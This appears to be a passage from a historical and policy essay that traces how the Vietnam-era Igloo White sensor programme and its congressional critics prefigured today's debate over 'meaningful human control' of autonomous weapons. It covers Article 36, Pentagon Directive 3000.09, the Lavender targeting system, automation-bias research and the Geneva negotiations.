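The trade press was writing about the programme before any senator complained. In February 1970 *Product Engineering* warned that Congress was about to finance another multibillion-dollar project "while learning almost nothing" about its size or cost. Westmoreland had described the Army's version in a public speech in October 1969, and the *Oregon Daily Emerald* says that six months passed before anyone in Congress asked a critical question. Congress was partly to blame for its ignorance, since members and their staffs could have read the same magazines as the contractors.

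Those magazines, however, were for people who hoped to build the equipment, and a senator was unlikely to read them to learn who was dying in Laos. A fuller account for general readers came in June 1972, after the sensors had been working in Laos for four and a half years. *Harper's Magazine* published the condensed results of a study of the Indochina air war by scholars and activists at Cornell University. An essay for openDemocracy later used the study to trace the origins of drone warfare.

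The hearings also make it doubtful that Congress would have stopped the programme if it had known earlier. Goldwater was enthusiastic before he heard any evidence, and the Emerald writer found the mood of the sessions "adulatory". But Proxmire had only asked the Senate to examine the system before paying for more, and approval by a three-man subcommittee in closed session was a poor substitute for that examination.

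Even Proxmire's inquiries were mostly about money and performance. In his speech he warned that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, yet none of his seven questions to Laird mentioned civilians. Neither did any of the seven he sent to GAO that August, which covered topics such as duplication between the services, foreign sales and use by the police. He also told GAO "I do not accept classified information", because he wanted a report he could make public. GAO's report gave the programme's cost to the nearest hundred thousand dollars, but to keep it unclassified GAO left out the available statistics on how much the military believed its strikes had destroyed.

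Dickson tried to learn more by having Pentagon files declassified, but his biography doesn't specify which files he sought or whether he obtained them. The files could contain only what the Air Force had written down, and nobody had seen what the bombs hit in many of the strikes that relied most on sensors.

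## Did the 1970s warnings anticipate the call for meaningful human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, published 40 years after Igloo White closed. The group was responding to British military doctrine from 2011, in which the Ministry of Defence described drones that search for a type of target and report it to a supervisor. The ministry added that letting such a drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Meanwhile, ministers were promising Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The group asked what this promise meant, since a person sets the limits of even the most independent weapon's mission.

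Article 36 proposed some minimum conditions for meaningful human control. People planning an attack must know about the area around the target, why a particular object was suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and later. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. In a background paper for a UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. The paper also said that people must make their judgement while the information is still fresh, and may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time.

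Article 36 attached these conditions to "individual attacks". The laws of war place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the group reasoned that a person must make a new legal judgement about each attack, and that a machine may not go from one to the next on its own. It feared that governments would define "attack" so broadly that one approval covered everything a weapon did over a wide area. The Jasons' plan of 1966 would have had much the same effect, because if aircraft strike every detected target, the last real human decision is where to put the sensors.

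Others soon used the phrase more loosely. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that it was spreading without the words "individual attacks", so it could also mean control over a whole weapon system or some of its functions. Human Rights Watch (2016) used it for control over selecting and engaging targets.

### The American standard

The United States had its own wording before Article 36 published its paper. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It also requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the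 law of war.

Judgement is a looser requirement than control, because a commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no power over the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" also lets the required amount vary with the situation, which is why Article 36 preferred "meaningful", though it conceded that either word is vague until governments define it. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, a point made in an article defending such weapons in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

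The directive's wording may be about to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a yearly review, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide.

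The Senate Armed Services Committee, whose subcommittee reviewed the electronic battlefield behind closed doors in 1970, wants to put the standard into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could not rewrite that law itself, as it can its own directive.

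### The old complaints and the new conditions

Proxmire's complaint that sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children comes closest to the later demand. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memo for UN delegates, describes "proxy indicators", such as heat or shape, that a weapon uses instead of identifying the object itself. Its example was an artillery shell that searches an area for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Igloo White used engine noise and vibration as its proxies.

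Article 36 accepted that a commander could make up for a crude sensor by limiting its use to a small area and a short time, so that he knew who else might be there. Ambassador Sullivan's veto over sensor strings in Laos was this kind of control. But the sensors monitored a whole road network for about five years, and by Article 36's reasoning, control weakens as the area and time grow.

Human control does not guarantee that an attack will distinguish civilians from combatants, however. A commander could know exactly what 150 acres of bomblets will do to a road and the hamlet beside it, order the strike and accept responsibility for it. The attack could meet all the group's conditions and still kill the villagers Proxmire was worried about. The law against indiscriminate attacks has to protect them, because the demand for human control is mainly about who decides.

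The worry about distance matches the call for meaningful human control less closely. The conditions set no limit on how far away an operator may be, and a drone crew with hours of video may meet them better than a frightened infantryman. The worry about operators' ignorance does carry over. The blip in the Oregon Daily Emerald article resembles an example in Article 36's memo, in which a person "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and knew nothing else. The group said that this would not be meaningful control.

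None of the conditions addresses the fear that leaders will find remote wars too easy to start, though critics of drones still share it. In *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare*, Ling (2024) draws on her service as a technical sergeant in the US drone surveillance programme. She finds "something profoundly wrong with telecommuting to combat" and thinks it makes war far too easy for politicians.

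Secrecy falls partly under accountability. The group's 2016 paper extends responsibility from the commander to the people who build a system and supply its information, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a legislature about the weapon, which could therefore meet the definition of meaningful human control without any senator knowing it existed. Proxmire would have recognised Article 36's separate complaint in 2013 that Britain kept its legal reviews of new weapons secret and had not promised to inform Parliament before deploying an autonomous one.

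The 1970s critics said little about having time to judge or the power to stop. They came closest in Proxmire's remark about losing control of scattered explosives and the Emerald writer's joke about a weapon that doesn't recognise a surrender flag. Speed worries people much more now. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace the humans who are supposed to authenticate its results.

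### Lavender and the gravel mine

Igloo White kept people between the signal and the bomb, so it most resembles today's decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve. Journalists have described in detail one such system, Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2025) summarises the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting on it. According to her summary, Lavender learned from data about known fighters, gave everyone in its population data a score from 1 to 100, and marked about 37,000 people as probable militants. One source told Abraham that he spent roughly 20 seconds on each, checking only that the person was a man.

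Abraham relied on sources inside Israeli intelligence. The Israeli military disputes the account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 helped to found, accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each strike. But in a statement that Ling quotes, the coalition sees a "loss of meaningful human control" in Lavender's use.

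The officers who directed Commando Bolt strikes from their screens knew much less about their targets than Lavender's users could have known, but they had to judge for themselves whether the sensor activations were a convoy. In Gaza, according to Abraham, the software had already selected the target, and the reviewer used almost none of the data behind the score. The settings also differed, because the Air Force was looking for trucks on a military road where it believed few civilians remained, while Lavender picked out individuals from a civilian population.

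The air-dropped mines in Laos were closer to autonomous weapons, because they went off with no operator involved. A footstep triggered them, which is a very crude way to identify an enemy soldier. Arguably, a mine isn't an autonomous weapon because it can't sort targets, though this distinction makes little difference to the person who steps on it. The Department of Defense excludes mines from Directive 3000.09, so its standard of human judgement would not cover the part of the electronic battlefield that involved the least human judgement.

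Some analysts want to count the whole network as the weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in a CSIS paper that the Pentagon's definition should include software that selects targets and directs weapons, not just the drone or missile. Article 36 made the same point in a 2013 endnote, explaining that a computer could use information from a drone in one place to start a strike from a weapon in another, with no human involved. The army Westmoreland forecast in 1969 might have been an autonomous weapon in this sense, but Igloo White was not, because people had to pass each target along.

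### When people defer to a machine

A 20-second review might be useful if the reviewer were willing to disagree with the machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested that willingness in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers playing the operator of an armed drone saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as friend or foe. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was friend or foe and decide whether to fire. They then received a robot's assessment and could change their minds. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that it could be wrong.

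When the robot's answer differed from theirs, the volunteers usually changed their minds. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers about 50 percent, so they would have done better without the robot.

These volunteers were not trained analysts, and a person relying on a half-second memory has good reason to welcome a second opinion, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a military reviewer would defer. They do show that a person can make the final decision and still add nothing to it. Igloo White's analysts may have been less inclined to defer because they knew that thunder and frogs set off the sensors, whereas a reviewer who sees a score beside a man's name has less reason for doubt.

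### Who gave the warning first?

Arthur Kanegis described computers deciding whom to kill before Dickson did. He testified in Detroit early in 1971, where veterans had gathered to describe what American forces were doing in Indochina. Kanegis was not a veteran himself but a researcher for a Quaker project on the arms industry. In the transcript, Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), he opens with "a simple science fiction scenario". A man called "the earthman" slips out of his hut at night to meet five comrades. Sensors detect his steps and scent and record his words. A computer calculates that he is walking at 2.31 miles per hour, works out when the group will meet, and decides that their mission is dangerous. A second computer chooses the response. Computers then steer two aircraft over the six people and release a bomb, without a human making any decision.

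Kanegis told his audience that the Pentagon had planned this future for the 1970s. He then described the real Commando Bolt, in which an officer recognised the pattern of a target and sent in the jets. He added that the aircraft's computer released the bombs automatically, which goes further than Caine's account. A person had still chosen the target. He said the military was "starting with a lot of man-controlled elements" and moving towards computers.

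His imagined strike is closer to today's idea of an autonomous weapon than anything in Proxmire's speech. He described it in the same year as Dickson and Rothchild's magazine article and five years before Dickson's book. Proxmire had complained about the sensors and about Congress's ignorance the year before the article. The warnings were therefore already in circulation when Dickson added a book-length account of the programme, based partly on his own reporting.

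There is also no sign that Dickson influenced the people who later called for human control. Article 36 based its first paper on British doctrine and parliamentary answers, and the notes to its memo for delegates cite a UN investigator's report and a 2012 law journal article. Neither set of notes cites Dickson. Ling does not list him among her references. Suchman connects the Vietnam programme to Lavender but quotes Westmoreland, not Dickson. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) also discuss the sensors in Laos in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, and judge them "at best, mildly successful", but do not mention Dickson in the text.

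These are only a few works, and a campaigner may have read Dickson. But the resemblance can be explained without his influence, because anyone who thinks about a weapon that responds to a signal will soon ask what else could have caused the signal and who checked.

### Could more automation save civilians?

In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made the case for using AI to identify targets. He said that people make mistakes all the time in battle, and that misidentifying the target is the biggest cause of unintended attacks. If AI could identify targets better, he argued, fewer civilians and friendly troops would die. In remarks that Suchman quotes, Work called this a hypothesis still "to be proven", but he thought there was a moral imperative to pursue it.

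The war in Laos gives his view some support. If its sensors could have pinpointed a truck, the Air Force would have needed less area ordnance. Human judgement has also failed when the machine's data were correct. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. Ling points out that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

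Suchman replies that people who promise precision confuse hitting the chosen target with choosing the right one. She cites the journalist Azmat Khan, who studied more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. Khan found that the military had repeatedly failed to detect civilians or to investigate on the ground. The sensors used in that air war were far better than Igloo White's, but even a sharper picture of a man on a road may not show whether he is a fighter.

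So far, the two sides need not disagree. Better information is one of Article 36's conditions, and a commander with a better sensor has more control. The two sides would disagree if a machine identified targets more reliably alone than with a person checking it, which could happen if people overruled it mostly when it was right. Requiring the check would then lead to more deaths, but Article 36 would still insist on it because it thinks the law requires a human judgement however well the machine performs. Nobody has yet shown that a machine is more reliable alone in the mixed, crowded places where most civilians are at risk.

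Other critics think the phrase is too vague to be law. An engineer can't design a weapon to meet a standard of "meaningful" control, and a court would struggle to say when an officer had fallen short of it. Article 36 answers that it meant to start a negotiation and that governments should supply the detail. This is reasonable, although the group itself warned in 2013 that British policy would be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless" unless it was elaborated. The laws of war already contain open-ended terms, such as the ban on attacks that cause "excessive" civilian harm, and nobody can state in advance exactly how much harm is excessive. But officers and lawyers have been applying that term for decades, and they don't yet have any such experience with "meaningful human control".

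The supporters of autonomy in War on the Rocks have a more practical objection. They argue that keeping a human "in the loop" suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary weapons lack, since no one can recall an artillery shell. They would rather ask whether an accountable person used good judgement before the weapon was released. This test seems enough for a shell that is in flight for a minute, but it is much less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours, or for a mine that is still active after the people around it have changed.

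### The negotiations in Geneva

In 2013 Article 36 asked for a treaty. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts certain weapons. A group of government experts has been working on possible rules, but there is still no treaty. Governments disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding ones.

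Any rules must also define what they cover. International forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the subject in March 2026, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the same lack of agreement in the American debate. If the rules cover only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, they would have excluded Igloo White, and they will exclude a system like Lavender even if the person approving each target takes only 20 seconds.
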